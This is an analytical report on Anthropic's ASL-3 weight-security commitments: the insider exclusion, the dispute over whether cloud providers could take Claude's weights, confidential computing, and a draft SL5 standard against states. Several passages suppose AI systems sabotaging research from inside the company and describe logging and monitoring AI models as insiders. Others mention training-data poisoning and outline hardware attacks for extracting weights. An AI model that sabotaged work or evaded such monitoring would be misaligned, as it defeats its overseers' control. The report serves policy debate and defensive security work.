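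Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A new researcher who knows nothing about hacking is therefore a sophisticated insider if they can request access. A former intelligence-agency hacker who maintains the payroll software is a basic insider if they can't. The standard requires Anthropic to protect the weights from the hacker but not from the researcher, even though the researcher is in a much better position to steal them.

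The definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders also overlap. Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone who "does not have" access, so an engineer who could request access but hasn't fits both definitions. Anthropic presumably meant to count this engineer as sophisticated, since otherwise it had no reason to mention requests.

Anthropic didn't define state-compromised insiders, but the term ordinarily means people whom a government has recruited, coerced or otherwise brought under its control. The standard excludes them whatever their access. Excluding them was a small change, because the main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic through "insider compromise". The new footnote mostly removed an inconsistency. The larger change concerns employees with access who act for themselves or for someone other than a government.

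| Who takes the weights | Before 14 May | From 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| An employee without access, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| An employee with access, acting alone | In scope, as far as "most insider risk" went | Out of scope |
| An employee with access, bribed by a criminal gang | In scope, as far as "most insider risk" went | Probably out of scope |
| An employee recruited by a government | Mostly out of scope | Out of scope |
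| A criminal who hijacks the account of an employee with access | In scope | In scope |

The AI Safety Level 3 standard is meant to protect against criminal gangs but not against employees with access to the weights. Anthropic didn't explain which rule applies when a gang bribes such an employee.

### How many people the exclusion covers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the change on 23 May 2025, the day after the release. He relied on what Anthropic had published and had not audited its security. He pointed out that outsiders didn't know what share of employees the exclusion covered, because Anthropic hadn't given a number or explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights".

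Read narrowly, the phrase means the machines that store the weights or run the model, which a small team of engineers might maintain. It could also include the computers that staff use for experiments with the weights. Greenblatt guessed that the exclusion covered anyone who could work with the weights without going through a restricted interface known to be secure. That could be a large share of the technical staff.

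The number of sophisticated insiders was still unclear six months later. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) wrote that he and the people he had asked expected about 50 to 100. He thought the interpretation Anthropic's staff were defending implied 2,000 to 3,000, because it also seemed to count people at cloud companies. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied that insiders at the company would outnumber those outside it, but didn't give a figure.

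Perversely, the definition also removes employees from the standard's scope when Anthropic lets them request access, even though they might then be able to steal the weights. Replacing permanent access with temporary access doesn't bring anyone back into scope, because people who can request access also count as sophisticated. Anthropic can only bring people back into scope by reducing the number who can request access.

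### What two-party control has to stop

Anyone who can request the weights under two-party control is by definition a sophisticated insider, so the standard doesn't require the process to stop its legitimate users from stealing the weights. The process only has to stop people who aren't authorized to make requests, such as a hacker using a stolen account or a basic insider using a security key that a colleague left on a desk.

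Two-party control still makes theft harder for a dishonest employee with access. They must give a believable reason and get another person's approval, and the request leaves a record in their name. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to add several clearance levels, divide sensitive assets into compartments, and have outside experts simulate insider attacks. Even under ASL-2, it expected an insider risk programme to tie each person's access to their job.

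Anthropic probably has more protection against insiders with access to the weights than the standard requires. An Anthropic employee later added that the company might still treat a theft by an attacker the standard doesn't cover as a security incident. But Anthropic could now weaken its protection against these insiders, or never test it, and still meet the standard.

Testing that protection would be hard. Red-teamers playing an outsider might start with a stolen account and an invented reason for access, but those playing a sophisticated insider would start with a real project and a good reason, and could answer the approver's questions in person. An approver who made no mistakes could still grant access to someone planning to steal the weights.

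Stopping such a thief would probably require someone to watch how they used the access. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that a randomly selected second person might have to inspect all the code and commands whenever a researcher did anything unusual with the weights. Random selection would stop a thief from choosing a friend as the inspector. But if 100 researchers each did two hours of such work a day, and inspecting it took as long as doing it, the inspections would take 200 hours a day, the full working day of 25 people. That staffing expense is a good reason for Anthropic to hesitate before promising to stop insiders with access.

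### Hacked employees and honest ones

Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised cybercrime groups without meeting the older insider requirement, if the exclusion covered a large share of technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. The standard still covers such an attack because the attacker is an outsider, but the attacker has many of the powers of an insider whom the standard excludes.

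Some defences work against the hacker but not against a dishonest employee. An approver who phones the employee will discover a request forged by the hacker, but a dishonest employee would confirm their own request. An employee whose laptop has been hacked might also notice it behaving strangely. These differences mostly disappear if the hacker hijacks an approved session, because the controls that still work, such as limits on outbound data, would also hinder a dishonest employee. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong for hijacked sessions and weaker for hackers who have to make a new request.

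He also thought the change would make it harder for honest staff to judge Anthropic's security. An engineer who understands security can estimate how well the weights are protected by working out how they would steal them. Under the old wording, an engineer with access who found an easy way to steal them had some evidence that Anthropic was breaking its policy. Under the new wording, the company can answer that the policy doesn't promise to stop people with that engineer's access.

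The exclusion matters because outsiders can't inspect the systems, so employees are among the few people who might notice a failure. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying it out. An employee who finds a weakness can still report it, but the exclusion makes it harder to call the weakness a breach.

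### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, giving separate reasons for weapons and AI research. For weapons, it argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to a model without safeguards, and that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" didn't significantly affect the risk.

Karnofsky made a related argument in his November 2025 reply to Habryka. He said that a company already has selfish reasons to vet the people with authorised access and limit their number, so further security against them brings relatively little benefit. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought security against most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

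How convincing this is depends on how small the number is. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That comes to about 2 per cent for 20 people, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 39 per cent for 500. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the true rate may be far lower, since employees risk prison and would be obvious suspects. But an argument that relies on the number of people being small is hard to assess when the company hasn't published that number.

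The risk from a theft also depends on the thief's motive. An employee who believed that powerful models should be public might post the weights online, which would give everyone a model without safeguards, as in Anthropic's threat model. Selling the weights to a business rival would not directly give many people access to the model.

On weapons, Greenblatt answered that someone might steal the model for another purpose and that the copy might then spread widely. But he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters less at the weapons threshold.

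### The argument about AI research

Greenblatt objected more strongly to Anthropic's view that sabotage by AI systems, rather than theft, was the main danger at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not reach this threshold, so the objection concerned later models under the same standard.

Greenblatt argued that a model able to replace a junior researcher would also be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks. It could therefore speed up AI research considerably, and the danger would grow if a hostile or less careful developer obtained it. He guessed that a system just over the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. He thought the *AI 2027* forecasters, who had described a scenario of very rapid AI progress, would put the figure at around 2.

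ASL-3 security also has to be good enough until a model reaches the next threshold. On Greenblatt's reading, Anthropic might not require stronger security until AI made research about five times as fast, and it might notice that speed-up late because it is hard to measure. He thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

His figures are guesses, but his argument is the stronger one. A rival AI company would gain a great deal from an automated researcher, and its easiest way to get one may be to bribe someone who can already read the weights. The standard covers corporate espionage teams but excludes the employees they would most like to recruit.

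Anthropic's worry about sabotage by AI systems is also a reason for stricter controls on insiders. An AI system working inside the company has some of the same opportunities as an employee, so reviewing code, restricting access and monitoring activity would help prevent sabotage by either.

### Whether Anthropic had broken the earlier rule

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had failed to meet the old requirement before it changed the text. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic determined that it couldn't rule out the need for it. He asked why Anthropic would change the wording days before the release if its security already met the old version. If the security met only the new version, Anthropic might have been breaking its policy for a time before 14 May.

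Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 a precaution, but that doesn't remove the suspicion, because the requirement applied even while the need for it was uncertain.

Greenblatt acknowledged that Anthropic might have complied, and suggested how:

- It might have used temporary measures that met the old requirement but cost too much to keep.
- A late security assessment might have found a weakness, which Anthropic covered with temporary measures until it changed the policy.
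- It might have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, so that the old wording never applied to the model. Greenblatt hoped not, since this would mean that it made the decision in the last eight days before the release.

The policy allowed Anthropic to use a temporary substitute that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network built for that purpose. As a last resort, Anthropic would delete the weights. It hasn't disclosed whether it used any such measure for Opus 4. In February 2026 it was still only considering a mock-up of an isolated research network, so it probably hadn't moved its research onto one by May 2025, though storing one model's weights in isolation for a few days would have been much easier.

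Another innocent explanation is that the old wording was vague. "Most insider risk" could mean the risk from most employees, and Anthropic could meet that requirement by stopping everyone without access to the weights. If it meant most of the total risk, Anthropic would have to guard against people with access, because much of the risk probably comes from them. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic had said it would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and try to clarify the text in the next update. The new footnote may have been such a clarification. Anthropic may instead have believed it met the old requirement but found that it couldn't prove it.

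Anthropic relaxed a security requirement shortly before releasing the first model that had to meet it. Work on the change must have started before 14 May, because the board had to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and they also decide whether the company's safeguards meet it. The board's approval was a check on them, but the board isn't an outside auditor.

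Proving a breach would require evidence about Anthropic's security before 14 May and the date of its decision on Opus 4, and Anthropic has published neither. In October 2024 it disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy, including finishing a set of tests three days late. Its log of policy updates has no similar entry about insiders between then and May 2026. That is slight evidence that no breach occurred, but under version 2.2 Anthropic could report minor cases to the board in quarterly summaries, and it promised the public only periodic information.

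Anthropic published the new text with its reasons and a marked-up comparison. Greenblatt gave it credit for that, even though he accused it of weakening the requirement "quietly". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a less visible change, in which Anthropic dropped a promise to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. The main version history didn't explicitly mention this, although a linked comparison did. The insider change was much easier to find, but Anthropic called it a "minor revision", which is hard to defend for a change that excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights.

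If there was a breach, it probably did little harm by itself. Greenblatt didn't think temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal. He guessed that current models with no safeguards would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, which is serious but far from the end of humanity. He didn't explain how he reached that figure. He was more concerned that the public had to trust Anthropic on a question that would matter much more with later models.

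He also noted that most other companies had worse policies. He thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 protections, and that their developers had much weaker ones.

### What Anthropic has since promised

When it released Opus 4, Anthropic promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". It set no date or target.

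The exclusion became important in November 2025, when Habryka accused Anthropic of failing to protect the weights from its cloud providers. Karnofsky and Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, both cited the change of 14 May in reply. Karnofsky wasn't sure that his reading of "insider" was the usual one, and said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer or to change.

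Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes much further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, which would require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive. But this recommendation applies only once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, a much higher threshold than AI R&D-4, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following it alone. For AI that can help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" and doesn't mention insiders.

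Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, a term that now includes its own AI models. In February 2026, it aimed to be moving towards this by January 2027. Such monitoring could deter employees and catch some of them early, but Anthropic can't get the weights back if it detects a theft only after they have left its systems.

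## Cloud companies that hold copies of the weights

People outside Anthropic can also reach machines that hold Claude's weights. Amazon, Google and, since November 2025, Microsoft offer Claude through their cloud services, so each company holds copies of the weights in buildings that it owns, guards and staffs.

Many of Anthropic's controls don't apply in the cloud providers' data centres, so the weights are no safer than the least secure data centre that holds them. An Amazon technician who replaces a faulty part doesn't use an Anthropic laptop or need an Anthropic employee's approval to open the server. The provider also runs the network, so it might be able to get around a limit on outbound data, and its staff can carry a machine out of the building.

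### What Anthropic requires of its partners

The third-party environments criterion of the ASL-3 Security Standard, part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the rest of the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment" with different safeguards. A cloud company can therefore use different measures from Anthropic's, but they must satisfy the same standard. The criterion doesn't require Anthropic to publish the documentation. The RSP also has the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, including those with deployment partners, for consistency with the policy.

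In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that partners must have "equivalent security controls" and named nine controls. It didn't explain them, so the right-hand column gives their usual meanings.

| Control | What it usually means |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| Multi-party code review | More than one person checks each software change |
| Role-based access | Staff get only the permissions their jobs require |
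| Integrity verification | Systems check that nobody has altered the software |
| Logical separation | Software barriers keep one customer's systems apart from another's |
| Insider threat protections | The company vets and monitors its own staff |
| Audit logging | Systems record who did what |
| Penetration testing | Authorised testers try to break in |
| Access approval for model deployments | Someone has to approve access to the systems that run the model |

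These controls should hinder a hacker who breaks into the cloud company or a technician who acts alone. The list doesn't include physical security for data centres or limits on outbound data, although "equivalent" controls might cover both. Anthropic also didn't say who checks that a partner has the controls.

These controls offer much less protection against the cloud company itself, which operates them. Its managers decide who approves access, and its engineers maintain the logs. Anthropic considered attacks on cloud providers, which it classed as supply chain attacks, but it didn't discuss a provider that steals from its own customer.

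### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic in November 2025 of having no adequate defence against such a theft. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, makes an argument that can be set out in five steps:

1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
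2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in ordinary data centres, and any of them could field such a team.
3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give the team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. With that access, a competent team could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against these teams, and is probably breaching its policy.

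Habryka is not a security auditor and had not inspected the data centres. He inferred that many of them held the weights because the cloud services offered Claude in many regions. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or tamper-proof records of who approached the machines. Even if it did, it would have to trust the provider about which machine was where. An executive at the provider could have someone alter the access logs. The provider could also wait until it was setting up another server for Claude and send the new copy of the weights to a machine that its espionage team had prepared.

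He published the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, having sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months earlier. In a postscript, he guessed that this deal made the breach much worse. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be substantially less secure than Google's or Amazon's, so outside hackers might also get in. He stressed that he wasn't confident of this, and his only evidence was Microsoft's reputation.

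Anthropic could have made two objections to the claim that these companies are in scope, but neither appears in its public replies. One is that the standard excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level abilities, and a cloud company could be among them. Habryka considered this exclusion but concluded that it didn't apply, partly because a cloud company wouldn't need a new attack chain to steal weights from its own data centre. But the standard excludes these groups because of what they are capable of, regardless of the method they use. Google has the resources of a state and employs people to find zero-days. Anthropic excluded such groups because a stolen model would add little to their ability to do harm, and this is also true of Google, which has frontier models of its own.

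Habryka also gives a better reason for rejecting it. If Amazon and Google count as excluded groups, so do many other organisations with similar hacking ability, and it would be hard to keep the total near ten.

Under the standard, Anthropic also promises protection only against "most attackers' attempts". Many companies might spy on Anthropic and only a few host its models, so Anthropic could be defenceless against those few and still be protected against most. Counting companies would be a poor way to measure protection, though, because those that host Claude have far more use for the weights than most companies do, a point Habryka made by asking what Toyota would do with them.

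### How likely such a theft is

Habryka guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies has an espionage team capable of stealing the weights, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. If a company did so and the public found out, he expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

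In an exchange on Twitter he described conditions under which the theft might pay. Suppose that 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and that stealing Claude's weights would make this 10 percentage points more likely. The expected gain is:

30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value

If the theft would gain Microsoft 3 per cent of its value and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the theft pays on average as long as getting caught would cost Microsoft less than 30 per cent of its value.

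The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied to Habryka that executives don't make this kind of calculation about a felony that could send them to prison. He thought there was almost no chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers. His objection is strong, because shareholders would get most of the gain while the executives who gave the order would risk prison. The executives would also need engineers to run and study the stolen model, and any of them might report the crime. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud with much less to gain. That example shows that large companies sometimes do such things, but not how often.

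Even if theft is unlikely, that doesn't settle whether Anthropic is keeping its promise, because the standard names types of attacker without limiting them to those with a strong motive. Habryka didn't think hosting Claude in these data centres was especially reckless, and he had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically ambitious, but he cared more about whether the RSP meant anything.

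### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to all environments where it deploys models, including the cloud. He said it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He added that he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even if its senior executives backed the attempt. If so, he said, Anthropic was complying. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the 14 May change, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope, addressed the concern.

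That answer makes the first reply much less reassuring, because Anthropic can apply the same standard in every data centre and still have no defence against a provider's executives if the standard doesn't cover the threat they pose.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said outright that the scenario had been out of scope since 14 May. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners with executives' approval. He also thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable than it was in 2025.

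### Who counts as an insider

The change of 14 May excludes a cloud company's executives only if they are "insiders". Habryka took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. Karnofsky took it to include people at other organisations who have authorised access.

The wording of the policy favours Habryka. Anthropic applied the exclusion to "internal employees" and also referred to employees in its changelog. It covered partners in a separate criterion on third-party environments. In the ASL-2 standard, it also listed suppliers and the workforce under different headings. Habryka had discussed the question with 5 to 15 people, many with some cybersecurity background, and found nobody outside Anthropic who thought Karnofsky's reading was natural.

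General usage gives Karnofsky more support. He cited CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which counts anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources as an insider, including contractors and vendors. RAND's usage is mixed. Its 2024 study gave company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies that there are others, but a commenter who searched the study found that almost everywhere else it mentions only employees. The broader category also makes practical sense because people with authorised access are hard to stop for much the same reasons, whoever employs them.

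However, Habryka pointed out that the broader category of insiders would let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them. Anthropic would remain compliant because the recipient would now count as an insider. More generally, every new hosting deal would reduce the number of people the standard has to protect against.

Habryka's head count is 50 to 100 people on his own reading and 2,000 to 3,000 on Karnofsky's. The gap depends partly on what counts as access. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that few of them needed it to count as sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic had defined that group by access to "systems that process model weights", and people who run a data centre have access to the systems in it.

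Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around and still wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. The choice of definition decides whether the people in Habryka's scenario are in scope:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | A data-centre technician not authorised to access the weights | A cloud executive not authorised to access the weights |
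|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to systems that process the weights | In scope | In scope |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Out of scope | Probably out of scope |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights themselves | In scope | In scope |

Anthropic's exclusion of insiders probably can't be both small and broad enough to include Habryka's scenario. If insiders are only those with authorised access to the weights, few people are excluded, but executives and technicians who could reach the machines without authorisation remain within the standard's scope. The executives would be excluded only if Anthropic had authorised them to access the weights, which Habryka found hard to believe.

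Karnofsky's remaining defence was a guess that people who could log in to the same machines, but weren't authorised to access the weights, would find it quite difficult to steal them. He said he wasn't personally confident of this.

Habryka was 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his interpretation. That seems reasonable, and perhaps a little low, since the footnote is attached to the word "employees". But to prove a breach, he would also have to be right that a cloud company could extract the weights fairly easily.

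### Whether a cloud company could read the weights

Another commenter disputed that claim, using Amazon's cloud service as an example. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software underlying its cloud servers, so that no employee can access customers' data, even for maintenance. The security company NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. By this account, even a technician standing next to a server running Claude could not read the data on it.

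This is good evidence that a dishonest employee would struggle to steal the weights alone. It is weaker evidence about a theft ordered by Amazon's executives, because Amazon designs and maintains the Nitro System and might be able to alter it on a few machines. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could get unencrypted weights out of a typical rack of servers running Claude.

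Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust the host. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or while they travel over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them. They are then readable in the machine's memory, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy them. With confidential computing, they stay encrypted in memory outside a protected part of the hardware. A typical system works like this:

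1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
2. When a server starts, the chip sets up a protected area and calculates a fingerprint of the software in it.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip should have and sends it to the owner of the weights. Engineers call this step attestation.
4. The owner's system checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint matches approved software. Only then does it release the key that decrypts the weights.
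5. The server runs the model inside the protected area. The host's administrators see only encrypted data.

If all of this works, an administrator who copies the server's memory gets nothing usable, and an executive who diverts a new copy of the weights to an unapproved machine doesn't get the key needed to decrypt it. The owner no longer has to trust the host's staff or most of its software.

The guarantee is weaker against a host with physical control and plenty of time. Attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the server's location or who has physical access to it. An espionage team could run the approved software on a genuine chip, receive the key in the normal way, and then attack the hardware. It might, for example, tap the wires between the processor and its memory, or disturb the power supply to cause errors it can exploit. The protection must also cover the specialised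 AI chips and the connections between them, because a large model's weights are spread across many chips.

The owner must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Google and Amazon both design AI chips, and Claude runs on some of them. When the host also designed the chip, attestation depends partly on trusting the host. A chip from an independent manufacturer would give more assurance, because to get around attestation the host would have to defeat the chip's defences or get the manufacturer's help.

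Anthropic published a paper on using these methods to run AI models. Habryka wrote that most of the measures in it were not yet standard in data centres, and took its framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's providers didn't fully comply with it. This inference is plausible but weak, because companies often recommend measures they have already adopted in part. Confidential computing is not among the nine controls Anthropic listed for partners in May 2025, though some are broad enough to include parts of it. Outsiders can't tell how hard the theft would be without knowing which protections each provider uses.

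### Whether later versions settled the wording

Habryka would have preferred Anthropic to fix the policy by openly exempting the major compute providers. Failing that, he suggested that it use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky, who had promised to push for a clarification, also came to doubt that the RSP should contain so much detail.

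In the next version, released in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy instead of clarifying the footnote. Its announcement of the rewrite mentions insiders only in a plan to monitor the behaviour of people and AI systems inside the company. Its summaries of the later changes, up to version 3.3 in May 2026, don't mention who counts as an insider either.

In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", so it evidently doesn't think that all insiders are employees. But the same passage then discusses restrictions on employees and contractors, so the "other insiders" may be Anthropic's own contractors. The passage also applies only at the much higher threshold for automated research.

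The new policy does make Anthropic's priorities clearer. For AI that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers show that individuals and relatively small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. This is close to what Karnofsky said the old standard was for. A theft ordered by a cloud company's executives is a very different scenario, so a reader of the new text would be less likely to expect protection against Google. But Anthropic still promises to keep up the ASL-3 protections, and Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about whether those had to stop a cloud company.

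For automated research, Anthropic comes nearer to the exemption that Habryka wanted. Under its recommendations, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. This could benefit cloud companies that joined such a regime, but the regime would have to exist first. In the meantime, Anthropic's risk reports may be redacted to remove details about the organisations it works with, including possibly what it requires of a particular cloud company.

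## State attackers and what it would take to stop them

Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 protections would stop a government that sets out to steal Claude's weights, and its critics say they wouldn't. The two sides disagree about whether that is acceptable, and about how capable a model can become before it no longer is. The answer depends partly on how long stronger protection would take to build.

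### What SL4 and SL5 add

RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard state operations, which have budgets of up to $10 million. It designed SL5 to stop most top-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion, by the most capable states.

SL4 combines stricter versions of controls that Anthropic already had with precautions against tactics criminals rarely use, such as getting a spy hired. For SL5, RAND emphasised physical limits on bandwidth, hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

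In February 2026, Anthropic used RAND's view of SL5 to explain why it was changing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its announcement of the new policy quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that had prepared could switch to it within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 the group published the first draft of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, which focuses on the measures that take longest to put in place. They thanked Jason Clinton, three other Anthropic employees and OpenAI's head of security for their contributions, but noted that these people don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

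The draft assumes RAND's strongest attacker, comparable to a team of 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker has the resources to hack a company, bribe its staff and tamper with its hardware all at once.

| Area | What the draft requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers | Long-distance links may not be safe from a state even with both devices |
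| Buildings | Shielding against radio emissions, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them | Companies have to plan for this years ahead |
| AI chips | Chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or attacks the chip physically | Current chips fall short |
| Staff | Five grades of vetting and monitoring, with the strictest for people who work most closely with the weights | Companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help |
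| Parts and data | Tests for tampered components, and screening of all outside data before AI systems use it | Nobody has a reliable way to detect data designed to corrupt a model |

The building rules come from US intelligence agencies' standards for rooms where people handle secret material. Only staff with the highest grade of vetting could enter without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. At least one of these highly vetted employees would also have to take part in any operation on the weights.

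These rules treat insiders differently than ASL-3 does, which does not require protection against employees who can request access to systems that process the weights. A state can spend years recruiting such an employee, so a company that wants to stop states has to protect the weights from these employees too.

The chips may be the hardest part for an AI company to fix by itself. Thiergart and colleagues cited Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code. If an attacker defeats that processor, the AI chip's protection may fail too. Chip makers generally don't promise that these protections will survive physical attacks. An AI company can ask for better hardware, but new security features take years to develop, so it has to ask while the chip is still being designed.

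Besides the weights, the draft covers research software, the data going into a model and the answers coming out. A state might, for example, corrupt the training data to sabotage a rival's model or train an imitation on a model's answers. Companies would therefore have to stop attackers from changing or disabling their systems as well as from copying files.

### What SL5 would cost in research speed

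Thiergart and colleagues didn't estimate how much their requirements would slow research, but some delays are easy to foresee. Their design keeps the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", where researchers could not write code and run it interactively. Every program would have to be tested and cryptographically signed before it could run. A researcher who now changes a line, sees what happens and changes it again would have to wait after each change.

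Suppose a researcher normally tries 20 small changes in an eight-hour day. If testing and signing each change took an hour, and each change depended on the result of the last, the researcher could try at most eight a day. The hour is an invented figure, and automation might shorten it a lot, but even short delays add up in work made up of many small steps.

Some safety research would slow down as well. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model works internally, requires direct access to the weights, so it would have to happen inside the enclaves. Better protection against theft might therefore delay a company in finding out whether its own model is dangerous.

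The design reduces the burden by allowing faster work elsewhere on the isolated network. AI models could write and run experiments there without full human review of the code, as long as the experiments stayed in confined environments with few permissions. This would help most with experiments that don't need the protected weights.

Anthropic hasn't published how much productivity it lost in its prototype isolated environments. The prototypes also can't show the full cost of SL5, because the company didn't focus on physical security.

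### How ready the companies were

Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* appeared on 30 May 2025, eight days after Anthropic released Opus 4. She estimated that most leading AI companies were just finishing SL2 and moving firmly towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some others were at "a much lower security point".

Thiergart stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish such information. She didn't say where Anthropic stood. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she worked with people across the industry, so she was better placed to judge than most outsiders, but she also had a reason to draw attention to the gap. Her estimate is well over a year old and predates Anthropic's 2026 hardening programme.

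Her assessment is consistent with what Anthropic has published, since the company appeared to meet some items on RAND's SL3 benchmark and only parts of others. If she was roughly right, no leading company was close to stopping an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence agency, let alone a top-priority one.

Thiergart explained why companies couldn't simply copy the government's methods. US security clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff aren't American citizens, and strictly separating information between teams would make research far too slow. Few leading engineers would move to a remote, guarded site. She suggested that the government could reward companies for better security with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. She also considered it an open question whether a company could run models for customers at SL5.

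### Whether protection against states can wait

The argument for delaying protection against states is that they gain little from a model that mainly helps amateurs make weapons, so stronger security isn't needed until a model crosses the higher weapons threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025. On this view, protecting every model against states would use a lot of money and research time on models that don't need it.

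The argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but it doesn't cover everything a state might want from Claude. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because the hackers were using Claude on Anthropic's servers. A state with its own copy of the weights could run a similar campaign without Anthropic detecting it.

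The SL5 Task Force favors starting early because this protection takes a long time to add. Thiergart and colleagues wrote mainly for a company whose models are close to fully automating AI research, because they expect states to have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such models. A company that waited until its models reached that point would have no time to construct buildings, design chips or vet staff.

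Anthropic's own forecast strengthens this argument. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force hopes companies will have the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, the most valuable models would exist for one to nearly three years before anyone could protect them at SL5. Anthropic's target date for its general security improvements, 1 July 2027, is also later than early 2027.

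The forecast could easily be wrong, and early preparation would then look wasteful. But a company could hedge by starting with the slow parts. Designing a data centre so that it can later meet the standard costs much less than operating under the full standard now.

Oliver Habryka, who had accused Anthropic of leaving the weights exposed to cloud companies, thought the promise of protection against states had never been realistic. He describes his background in computer security as amateur. He argued that attackers have had the advantage over defenders for decades and that practically no large computing project has kept states out. He says he had often told Anthropic employees that the company would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them. According to him, most dismissed this, and many told him to defer to Clinton, who they said was on track to meet the requirements.

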